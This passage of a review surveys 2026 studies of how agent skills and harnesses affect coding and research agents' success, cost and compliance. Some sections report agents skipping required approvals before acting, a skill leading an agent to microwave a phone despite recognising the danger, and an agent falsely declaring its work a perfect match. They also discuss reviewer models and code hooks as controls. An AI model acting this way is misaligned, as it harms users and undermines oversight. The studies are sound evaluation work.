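The researchers tried several ways to shorten a skill. A simple program kept some of the original sentences and deleted the rest. A language model rewrote the skill as short instructions, either in plain text or under headings with labelled fields. In another version, the agent received only selected parts of the skill. Including the different agent models and comparison conditions, the study had ten conditions and 1,200 runs.

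| What GPT-5.4 mini received | Skill length in tokens | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | $0.0078 |
| Original skill | 4,550 | 42.5% | $0.0062 |
| Shortened by a program | 3,566 | 44.2% | $0.0066 |
| Rewritten as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | $0.0066 |
| Rewritten under headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | $0.0075 |
| Selected parts | 2,080 | 34.2% | $0.0071 |

None of the shorter skills saved money. Every call includes the whole conversation so far, but the provider gives a large discount on text it has processed recently. In these runs, 95% of the input qualified for the discount. The skill is near the start of the conversation, so shortening it removes text that was already discounted. Most of the cost comes from the work the agent does, such as reading files and running commands.

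The apparent increases in cost are about a tenth of a cent or less, which is too small to matter. Xu and Wu's runs were also short, averaging under 51,000 tokens in every condition, while Li and colleagues recorded about 1.3 million per run for the same model in OpenHands, so the exact costs won't apply to other set-ups.

SkillsBench's own figures support the view that the agent's behaviour affects the cost of a run more than the length of the skill does. With skills, the average cost of a run with Opus 4.7 fell from $10.99 to $6.37 in OpenHands but rose from $5.21 to roughly $6.74 in Claude Code. A skill can save an agent a lot of fruitless searching or give it extra work.

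Shortening the skills didn't clearly improve success either. The program's version scored 1.7 points higher than the original, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5 points lower to 9.2 points higher. This counts against the idea that length itself was lowering the agents' success. Very long skills could still do harm, since the program's version was only 22% shorter.

Rewriting a skill may make it less effective. The version with headings scored 13.3 points below the original, perhaps because the rewriting model dropped details that the agent needed. The difference isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.080). Using a larger model for the rewriting didn't help.

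Using a larger model as the agent helped much more. With the original skill, GPT-5.5 solved 64.2% of the tasks, 21.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.4 mini, at about 6.5 times the cost. A developer with a good skill has little reason to spend time compressing it.

### When the agent has to find the skill

In SkillsBench, the agent is given the right skills. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has to find them itself. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times in each of six settings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

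| Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

In the second setting, which is close to SkillsBench's own, skills added 15.8 points. The February edition had reported a gain of 13.9 points for the same model and harness. Liu and colleagues therefore confirm the benchmark's main result, but they also show how much it depends on favourable conditions. When the agent had to search a collection without the curated skills, the gain fell to 3 points, which could be chance.

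Much of the loss occurred even when the agent didn't have to search for anything. Adding irrelevant skills to bring the total to five lowered the result by 7.7 points. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it had only those, and in 31% when they were mixed with others. This suggests developers should be careful about installing skills "just in case", even if the descriptions take up little of the context window.

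Searching added another problem, because even the best method missed some of the curated skills for a task. That method let the agent try different search terms, inspect the results and search again. On average, its top five results included 65.5% of the curated skills. A single search using the task description found 47%.

Qwen3.5's result also fell sharply, from 41.2% to 31.6%, when it could choose which skills to load. Adding irrelevant skills did not lower the result further (33.7%), but searching for skills lowered it to 26.7%. When the collection lacked the curated skills, Qwen3.5 solved 19.7% of tasks, slightly below the 20.5% it solved without skills.

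By contrast, Kimi K2.5 did about as well when it could choose its skills (38.9%) as when it had to load them all (38.5%), and it still solved 33.5% when it had to search. Its score dropped sharply only when the curated skills were missing from the collection, to 19.8%, slightly below the 21.8% it achieved with no skills.

These results also help answer a question SkillsBench left open, whether extra text of any kind would improve an agent's work. Kimi loaded a general-purpose skill in 38% of its runs and Qwen in 55%, but neither performed better as a result, so the content of the curated skills evidently matters.

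Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting the agent adapt the skills it found. The agent first tried the task, judged which skills had helped, and combined the useful parts into new skills before starting again. This raised Claude's result from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. Without them, the result barely changed (38.4% to 37.9%). Adapting skills can make good material easier to use, but it didn't supply knowledge that was missing from the collection.

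They then tried Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 general computing tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found and 65.5% after adapting them. The 65.5% is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't include an agent that gets a trial attempt and no skills, so some of the improvement may come from the trial attempt itself.

The large gains in SkillsBench and the small ones in this study are therefore compatible. A team that writes a good skill for a job it does every week gives its agent help similar to what SkillsBench's agents received, and can reasonably hope for a large improvement if the model lacks the necessary method. Someone who gives an agent thousands of public skills and hopes it finds a useful one should expect a much smaller improvement.

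### Large libraries and memory

Most agents in regular use fall between these cases. They have a library of installed skills, and many also keep notes from earlier sessions. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design for testing both, but has no results yet.

They plan to run 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley. Each agent will attempt the tasks with no skill, with a skill chosen by a person, and with an installed library of skills from which it must choose for itself. If an agent scored 40% without skills, 60% with the person's choice and 50% with the library, it would have achieved half of the possible gain with the library, and the difficulty of choosing would account for the other half.

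Every condition will run with memory off and with memory on. If an agent has already solved a similar task, its notes may describe the same procedure as a skill, and the skill may then add nothing. Memory also makes repeated runs misleading, because an agent could do better on its third attempt by remembering the first two. With memory off, each run will start in a new workspace with no access to earlier sessions.

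Researchers in materials science and biology supplied the tasks and the skills they use for this work. In one task, the agent must identify a crystal from its X-ray pattern and measure its structure. The scoring program gives partial credit for the quality of the measurements, but no credit if the agent identifies the wrong crystal.

Running every model in every harness should separate the effects of models and harnesses much better than SkillsBench did, because SkillsBench ran only three models in every harness. But outsiders won't be able to check whether the skills contain answers, because some skills remain their contributors' private property and the researchers describe each one only by its purpose. BraneMatrix, the company behind Ginkley, also employs the study's corresponding author. The study's biggest weakness is that it has only four tasks so far. The planned 3,168 runs may show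 precisely how agents perform on those tasks, but they can't show whether the same pattern holds for other kinds of work.

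## Whether agents follow their skills, tested by Skill-Use

SkillsBench checks whether an agent produced the right result, not whether it followed the skill's instructions. An agent can ignore a skill and still finish the task, or follow most of it and leave out an important step. In a medical example from *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a skill tells the agent to delete doctors' notes and session files after processing them, and to remove patient details from the logs. In the test, the agent updated the program that handles uploads but left `note.txt` and `summary.json` on the disk. A user who saw only the working upload page would have no reason to suspect a privacy breach.

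This matters little if the agent skipped an instruction about slide layout. But if a company uses a skill to make agents get approval before a release, an agent that releases a working website without approval has failed, and testing the website won't reveal that failure.

### How Skill-Use scores an agent

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) measures whether agents find and follow skills. Its benchmark pairs 79 real skills with 177 tasks in nine domains, including databases, security and business operations. The researchers tested eight models in both Claude Code and Codex.

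Skill-Use scores a requirement only if a strong model would be unlikely to meet it without the skill, so ordinary good practice earns no credit. The procedure the skill prescribes never appears in the user's request.

Suppose a skill for web services says to limit traffic per user, not per internet address, and never to edit the live configuration. A user asks the agent to protect a login page from overload. The benchmark would score three things:

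- **Trigger** is 1 if the agent opens the full skill and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Compliance** is the share of required steps that the agent carries out, with more important steps counting for more. Here, the agent would get credit for setting the limit per user.
- **Boundary** is the share of prohibitions that the agent respects, weighted in the same way. Here, it would get credit for leaving the live configuration alone.

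The overall score combines them:

Skill-Use = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

An agent that opens the skill, meets 60% of the requirements and respects every prohibition scores 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. The same work done without opening the skill would score 0.

Where possible, programs check the agent's files and recorded tool calls. GPT-5.4 judges the remaining items yes or no, with instructions to rely on what the agent did, not what it claimed.

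### Opening a skill and following it

| Model | Claude Code: opened skill | Compliance once opened | Skill-Use | Codex: opened skill | Compliance once opened | Skill-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 97% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 86% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
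| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 68% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 71% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 0.59 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.19 | 71% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

No agent followed its skills reliably. Even after opening a skill, the best agents met only about 64% of its requirements. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 followed the skills it opened as well as Opus 4.8 did, but it opened only a third of the skills.

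The ranking changed with the harness. GPT-5.5 came first in Claude Code but third in Codex, its own company's harness. It opened skills just as often in Codex but followed them less closely. Qwen3.6-Max fell from fifth in Claude Code to last in Codex. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all improved in Codex because they opened skills about twice as often.

The different turn limits may also be a cause. Han and colleagues allowed 120 turns in Claude Code and 80 in Codex, so some Codex runs may have ended before the agent reached the later steps. This is unlikely to explain Qwen's result, since its Codex runs were the shortest of all.

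Small differences in the table mean little, because a run's score typically varied by about 0.14 when the judge scored the same 83 runs three times. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. The paper also gives lower Claude Code scores for Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek in a later analysis (0.26, 0.20 and 0.20). These scores fit the models' Trigger rates better, and the order of the three is the same in both versions.

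Agents were generally better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing required steps, except with skills for security and compliance. Reading the prohibitions seems to have made little difference. GLM's Boundary score, which measures how well an agent avoids forbidden actions, was 0.64 across all runs in Claude Code and 0.63 in those where it opened the skill. Kimi's was lower when it had opened the skill (0.46) than overall (0.58). The comparison is imperfect because the agents opened skills on some tasks and not others, but a good Boundary score may largely reflect actions the agent wouldn't have taken anyway.

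Han and colleagues tried to address unopened skills in Codex by putting the full text of the skills in the prompt from the start. This helped agents recognise when a skill was relevant, especially agents that had often missed this, but it barely changed how well they followed skills they would have opened anyway.

The models that were best at using relevant skills were often worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject matter but didn't need its procedure, the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the unnecessary uses. But the six models disagreed on only nine of these tasks, so the pattern is tentative.

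Han and colleagues also compared 779 runs in which Claude Code opened the skill with runs of the same model and task without any skills. Skills improved the finished work when the Skill-Use score was above about 0.5 and made it worse below that. They argue that a half-followed procedure is worse than none, because the agent commits to a method and doesn't carry it through. That may be right, but a run that fails for another reason, such as running out of time, would also score badly on both skill use and the finished work.

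### Reaching the goal the wrong way

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026) separates the two kinds of success. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. Their system uses AI agents to read a skill, set up the software it needs, write realistic tasks and discard faulty ones. It produced about 1,000 tasks from about 500 real skills. The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and harness on these tasks, with and without the skills.

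Each task has two hidden 100-point scoresheets, one for goal completion (whether the agent produced what the user wanted) and one for instruction-following (whether it worked the way the skill prescribes). In one task, the agent has to repair an outdated script. Hugging Face has replaced its command `huggingface-cli` with `hf`, and the skill contains instructions to use the new one. The goal scoresheet covers whether the script downloads the right model to the right folder, and the instruction scoresheet covers whether the old command still appears anywhere. Without the skill, the agent kept using the old command.

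| Model | Instruction-following, without skill | With skill | Goal completion, without skill | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 18.6 | 25.2 | 45.7 | 50.0 |

Skills changed how the agents worked much more than whether they reached the goal. Kimi K2.6 is the clearest example of why judging by the result alone can mislead. With the skill, it scored 92 for reaching the goal but only 60 for following instructions.

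The large gains in instruction-following are partly a result of how the test is scored. The scoresheet is based on the skill, so an agent without the skill has to guess many of the rules, as Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Most models already scored close to the maximum for goal completion without a skill, so harder tasks might have shown a larger benefit on that measure.

The two tests' results for Opus 4.8 are closer than they look, even though its score of 88 here is much higher than its Compliance in Skill-Use. Opus scored nearly 60 here without the skill, whereas Skill-Use leaves out most requirements that a model would meet anyway. With the skill, Opus gained 28.2 of the 40.2 points it had missed without it, or 70%, which is fairly close to the 64% in Skill-Use. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 gained 54% of its missing points and Kimi 22%.

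The Tessl test was also easier in one respect, because the researchers told the agents that relevant skills were installed. A single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged all the work. Anthropic's models got the highest scores, possibly in part because the judge favoured them.

### Well-meant skills that cause failures

Following a skill more closely doesn't always help. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the skill itself caused problems. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on tasks from SkillsBench and a similar benchmark for software engineering, with no skill, with the benchmark's own skill, and with similar skills from public directories. When a run failed with one skill but succeeded without it or with another skill, they examined the records to find out why. They also did this when both runs succeeded but one used more tokens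 and more time than the other, and more than twice as much of at least one of them.

They confirmed 307 cases, in which 125 runs failed and 182 succeeded at a much higher cost.

| Result | What the skill led the agent to do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Carry out a required part incorrectly | 46 |
| Failure | Leave out a required part | 36 |
| Failure | Put the work in the wrong place | 24 |
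| Failure | Use software or settings that didn't match the test environment | 13 |
| Failure | Spend so long on the procedure that it didn't finish | 4 |
| Failure | Misjudge whether the skill suited the task | 2 |
| Higher cost | Test and check too much | 67 |
| Higher cost | Carry a long skill text through every call | 43 |
| Higher cost | Use a more elaborate method than necessary | 30 |
| Higher cost | Install or repair unsuitable software | 22 |
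| Higher cost | Explore the project too much | 17 |
| Higher cost | Read unnecessary supporting files | 3 |

Failures came far more often from agents treating a relevant skill's examples as a complete description of the job than from skills on the wrong subject, which caused almost none. In one task, the agent had to build a program that finds passages in documents and passes them to a language model. The user wanted four things to be adjustable: the size of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved, and the language model's settings. The agent copied the skill's example, which showed only the first three, so its work failed a test that another run passed.

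These numbers don't measure how often skills do harm, because the researchers looked for failures and counted only those. In 87 of the 125 failed runs, the researchers compared the skill with a different one, so it was worse than an alternative but not necessarily worse than no skill. An agent can also fail once and succeed the next time by chance, and reading the records reduces that problem but can't remove it.

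A harmless skill can also make an agent better at carrying out a harmful request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested five small or inexpensive models on related pairs of harmless and harmful requests, with and without skills that contained no malicious instructions. The skills raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent acted unsafely, from about 43% to 53%. In a simulated household, for example, one agent refused to microwave a phone, but when given a skill for household tasks, it microwaved the phone despite recognising the danger.

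Zhang and colleagues also gave agents unrelated text of the same length as the skills. With that text, the rate of unsafe actions was only 39%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. Removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the rate for the one model they tested this way. A skill that explains how to publish a post or complete a purchase evidently helps the agent do it even when it shouldn't.

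### Instructions that depend on each other

Many rules in a skill depend on other instructions. For example, a skill may let an agent send an email only after approval, or require it to restore the old version only if the new one fails. Chen and colleagues sort these relations into eight types. Their program found at least one such relation in 3,622 of the 3,751 public skills it could analyse, although their search partly targeted skills likely to contain them.

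SLBench, published in July 2026, turns such relations into 86 tests. In one, a skill for scheduling jobs requires the agent to finish by reporting each new schedule's identification number. The user asks for a schedule and a short note for the next shift. Codex with GPT-5.5 created the schedule and wrote the note but left out the number.

| Harness and model | Followed the rule | Broke it | Unclear |
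|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29.8% | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 57.0% | 9.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 32.6% | 39.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |

Opus 4.7 broke the fewest rules but also had the most unclear results. Excluding the unclear runs, the agents broke the rule in 49% to 70% of cases, with Sonnet 4.6 breaking it least often. Agents had particular trouble with conditions they had to meet before acting, such as getting approval. They did much better with instructions on what to do after a failure.

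Chen and colleagues stress that these rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They chose high-risk rules and often wrote requests that put mild pressure on the agent to take a shortcut. The scoring is also strict, because a run with evidence of both safe and unsafe behaviour counts as a violation. In a sample of 16 runs, giving priority to the safe evidence would have halved the violation rate, from 37.5% to 18.8%. Strict scoring makes sense when the unsafe evidence is a forbidden command that the agent actually ran.

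Unclear writing was only part of the problem. Three people read the skills for 12 cases and agreed on the safe action every time. But when the researchers made the rules in these skills more prominent, violations by Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 11 to 5. In another test, they left 11 skills unchanged and told the agent to make a checklist of the rules and check it before finishing, which cut violations from 11 to 4. Both results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose cases the agent had already failed, and it might have passed some on a second attempt without help.

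### Using a skill as a control

Given these results, a skill is a poor place to keep a rule that an agent must never break. The agent may not open the skill, and if it does, it may skip the rule or fail to notice when the rule applies. Better models improve more at opening skills than at following them. In Skill-Use, GPT-5.5 opened nearly every skill but still missed more than a third of the requirements, even in the harness where it did better.

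A company can't use the benchmarks to predict how often an agent will break the company's own rule, because they concentrate on requirements that models tend to miss. A short rule at the top of a skill may work much better than one deep in a long procedure, but the company would have to test this. Even an agent that obeys a rule 98 times in 100 is unsuitable if the two failures expose patients' records.

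The usual reply is to put any rule that must hold in code, which works well for several of the failures above. A harness could keep the doctors' notes in a temporary folder and delete it when the session ends, even if the agent never opened the skill. A program could copy the schedule's number into the shift note. A hook could block a release until it finds a record of approval, provided the agent can't create that record itself.

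Other rules are harder to turn into code. A program can check that a report contains a section on risks, but not whether the section is honest. Nor can it easily tell whether a request to publish something is harmful. For cases like these, a company can use a reviewing model, as Codex and Claude Code do. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B on harmful requests, using skills throughout:

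| Set of tests | Unsafe runs without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| Online services and other tools | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| Computer use | 66.2% | 20.0% |

The reviewer prevented many but not all unsafe actions. It also lowered success on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, because a mistaken refusal ended the run. An agent with both skills and the reviewer still completed more harmless tasks than one with neither.

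A skill is still useful alongside such code, for instance to specify whom the agent should ask for approval when a hook blocks a release. If a rule has to remain in text, a company can test whether the agent follows it by using a system like Tessl's to generate tasks from the company's own skill. The company should count how often the agent breaks an important rule, because an average score can hide that failure among dozens of minor successes. It should also repeat the test when it changes the model or the harness.

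## How the harness changes a model's task success

SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues designed to test skills, gave a first sign that the same model can do better in one harness than in another. Several studies from 2026 test this directly by changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same.

### Adding one part at a time

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts to Mini-SWE-Agent, which gives the model little more than a terminal. Their main test was ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program without its source code and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They used all 200 tasks and two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

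They tested five kinds of component:

- tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files
- a to-do list, which the harness reminds the model to update
- six general skills, for jobs such as diagnosing failed builds, which the model can load when it wants them
- context compression, which moves long outputs into files, trims old messages and summarises the conversation if it is still too long
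- subagents, either general ones for jobs such as design and testing, or specific ones that study the original program, compare it with the new one and review the final submission.

The table shows how each addition changed the results compared with plain Mini-SWE-Agent. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen and the second for DeepSeek.

| Addition | Score in points | Tool calls | Text sent to the model |
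|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 / +3.5 | +16% / +12% | +8% / +19% |
| To-do list | small gains | 0% / +1% | +21% / +4% |
| Skills | gains, larger for DeepSeek | +5% / −1% | +13% / +3% |
| Context compression | −4.9 / −3.9 | −40% / −69% | −54% / −77% |
| General subagents | losses | +51% / +83% | +10% / +52% |
| Specific subagents | +5.9 / +4.5 | +116% / +73% | +7% / −10% |
| Everything together | +7.4 / +6.2 | +131% / +84% | +16% / +7% |

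Context compression cut the most text but lowered the scores. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, so they may have stopped before finishing the work.

The specific subagents helped most, but Hu and colleagues designed them for this benchmark. The general ones made the results worse, so the gain comes from dividing a known job sensibly rather than from simply having subagents. The full version, which included the parts that had lowered scores on their own, scored 50.3 with Qwen, close to Claude Code's 52.3. The researchers don't report a version without those parts. They also give no margins of error, so the smaller gains could be chance.

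The records show that the additions changed how often the agent ran the program it was copying. To rebuild jq, a program for processing data, the agent in plain Mini-SWE-Agent ran the original 133 times to see what it did, but its copy passed only 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, the plain agent instead ran the original too little, only three times before writing its copy, which passed 62% of the tests. With the additions, it ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

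Hu and colleagues compared Mini-SWE-Agent with OpenCode as complete harnesses, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. On 300 repair jobs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle ones most and made almost no difference to the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%). On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained recent models heavily on repair jobs, so those models need less help from the harness on such work.

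### Planning and checking on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested general research questions, which require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He preregistered the study, meaning that he published his predictions and methods before collecting the data. Five models attempted 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, three times each, in three scaffolds, as he calls them:

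- ReAct, the standard loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
- planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides up the task, another does the work and a third reviews it
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out in a fresh context.

The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. This excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service, most of which used the two scaffolds with planners. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Counting them holds the service's fault against the scaffold, but excluding them may overstate the scaffold's benefit if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions.

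The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. The 28 points therefore measure the tools as well as the planning and reviewing.

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. That held among the Claude models on the easier questions, once he excluded the faulty runs. On the harder ones, the gap between scaffolds was largest for Opus, the most capable of the three. Planner-actor-rater clearly helped all three Claude models on the harder questions but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Adding structure could also lower accuracy. With planner-then-executor, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly, about 23 points below its best result.

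More tool calls didn't mean better answers. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while planner-then-executor averaged 6.4. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the best score on those questions (86%) and the lowest cost per correct answer ($0.23).

### When the ranking of models reverses

Models may rank differently when the harness changes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. The table shows how two leading models did on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

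| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands, which could be chance because each combination ran only once. Its drop from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in Pi is much harder to attribute to chance. Cost also varied by harness. Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

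Li, Zhou and colleagues read matching records to find out why the harnesses suited different models. One cause was how each harness handles a command that hangs. Kimi K3 had to move text in an image, and in both Pi and openJiuwen it started the image editor GIMP in a way that left GIMP waiting for input forever. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout. Kimi then worked out that its script lacked a command to quit GIMP, checked the image and passed.

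Astra avoids much of this trouble because it sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi. This helps explain why a minimal harness suits Astra and why Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks in the study. The records explain Kimi's results better than Claude's.

A written reminder was less useful than the time limit. openJiuwen prompts the agent to recheck every requirement before finishing, and Kimi received this reminder on 54 of the 63 tasks. The reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs the researchers read. In one task, Kimi had to design a game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared the wrong frames, declared the match perfect, and repeated the same faulty comparison when asked to check again.

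### Comparing a new harness with a second run

An agent's results can vary from run to run, so a difference between two harnesses may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both by running seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, and repeating many of the runs with nothing changed.

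On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and harness typically changed the result of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness also changed 13% of results, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent across four models differed by only 0.2 points.

Liu and Han also show that results from a single run can be misleading. They tested three harnesses with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, and in the first run the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, Mini-SWE-Agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the researchers combined the runs. With only 45 tasks, their method would detect a real difference of 13 points about half the time.

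Some harness effects were larger. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, probably in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a long reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above Mini-SWE-Agent. Cost also depended on the combination of model and harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks, but with Opus 5.5 the three harnesses cost nearly the same.

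Differences in tasks and harnesses may explain why these results don't match the big gaps in *Finding the Right Fit*. SWE-bench Verified consists of software repairs, where Hu and colleagues also found little difference for strong models. A missing time limit in a harness can also make a model fail many tasks. Across the studies, a harness that helps one model may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

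### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

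The two harnesses differ in what Astra can remember. Suppose it works out on its twentieth move that a certain button rotates a platform. In the Standard harness, Astra has to write this in its notes to use it later. The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so the discovery and the thinking behind it remain available. The adapter also uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

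The two headline scores came from tests with different reasoning settings. The table compares the harnesses at the same settings and gives the total cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
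| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Astra did much better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old messages instead of dropping them raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

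Compaction helped in the ARC games, whereas context compression lowered scores in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. This may be because compaction replaced a setup that threw old messages away, while compression replaced one, plain Mini-SWE-Agent, that let the model see its whole history.

ARC Prize treats Standard results as comparable across companies because every model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that each company designs for its own models, so two adapter scores may reflect different memory systems. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the Standard harness.

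An earlier argument for excluding special harnesses applies less well to this adapter, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any particular game. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence in a system built for particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

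OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products, because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction. Testing with those settings is better for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in practice. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, although they may still suit one model more than another.

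Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate a model's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the second score came from the Standard harness. The comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

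### Fitting models and harnesses to each other

It is tempting to ask how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness. A simple way to divide it would be:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect

On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude scored between 7.9 points above Astra and 30.2 points below it, depending on the harness. This gap would be constant if each harness affected both models equally. The value of a harness therefore depends on the model inside it, and no single percentage can describe it.

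Training is one source of this pairing effect. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while the models varied far less before that training. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a training system called Polar that improved one model by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer. The model may already have been well adapted to Qwen Code, so the extra training could add little.

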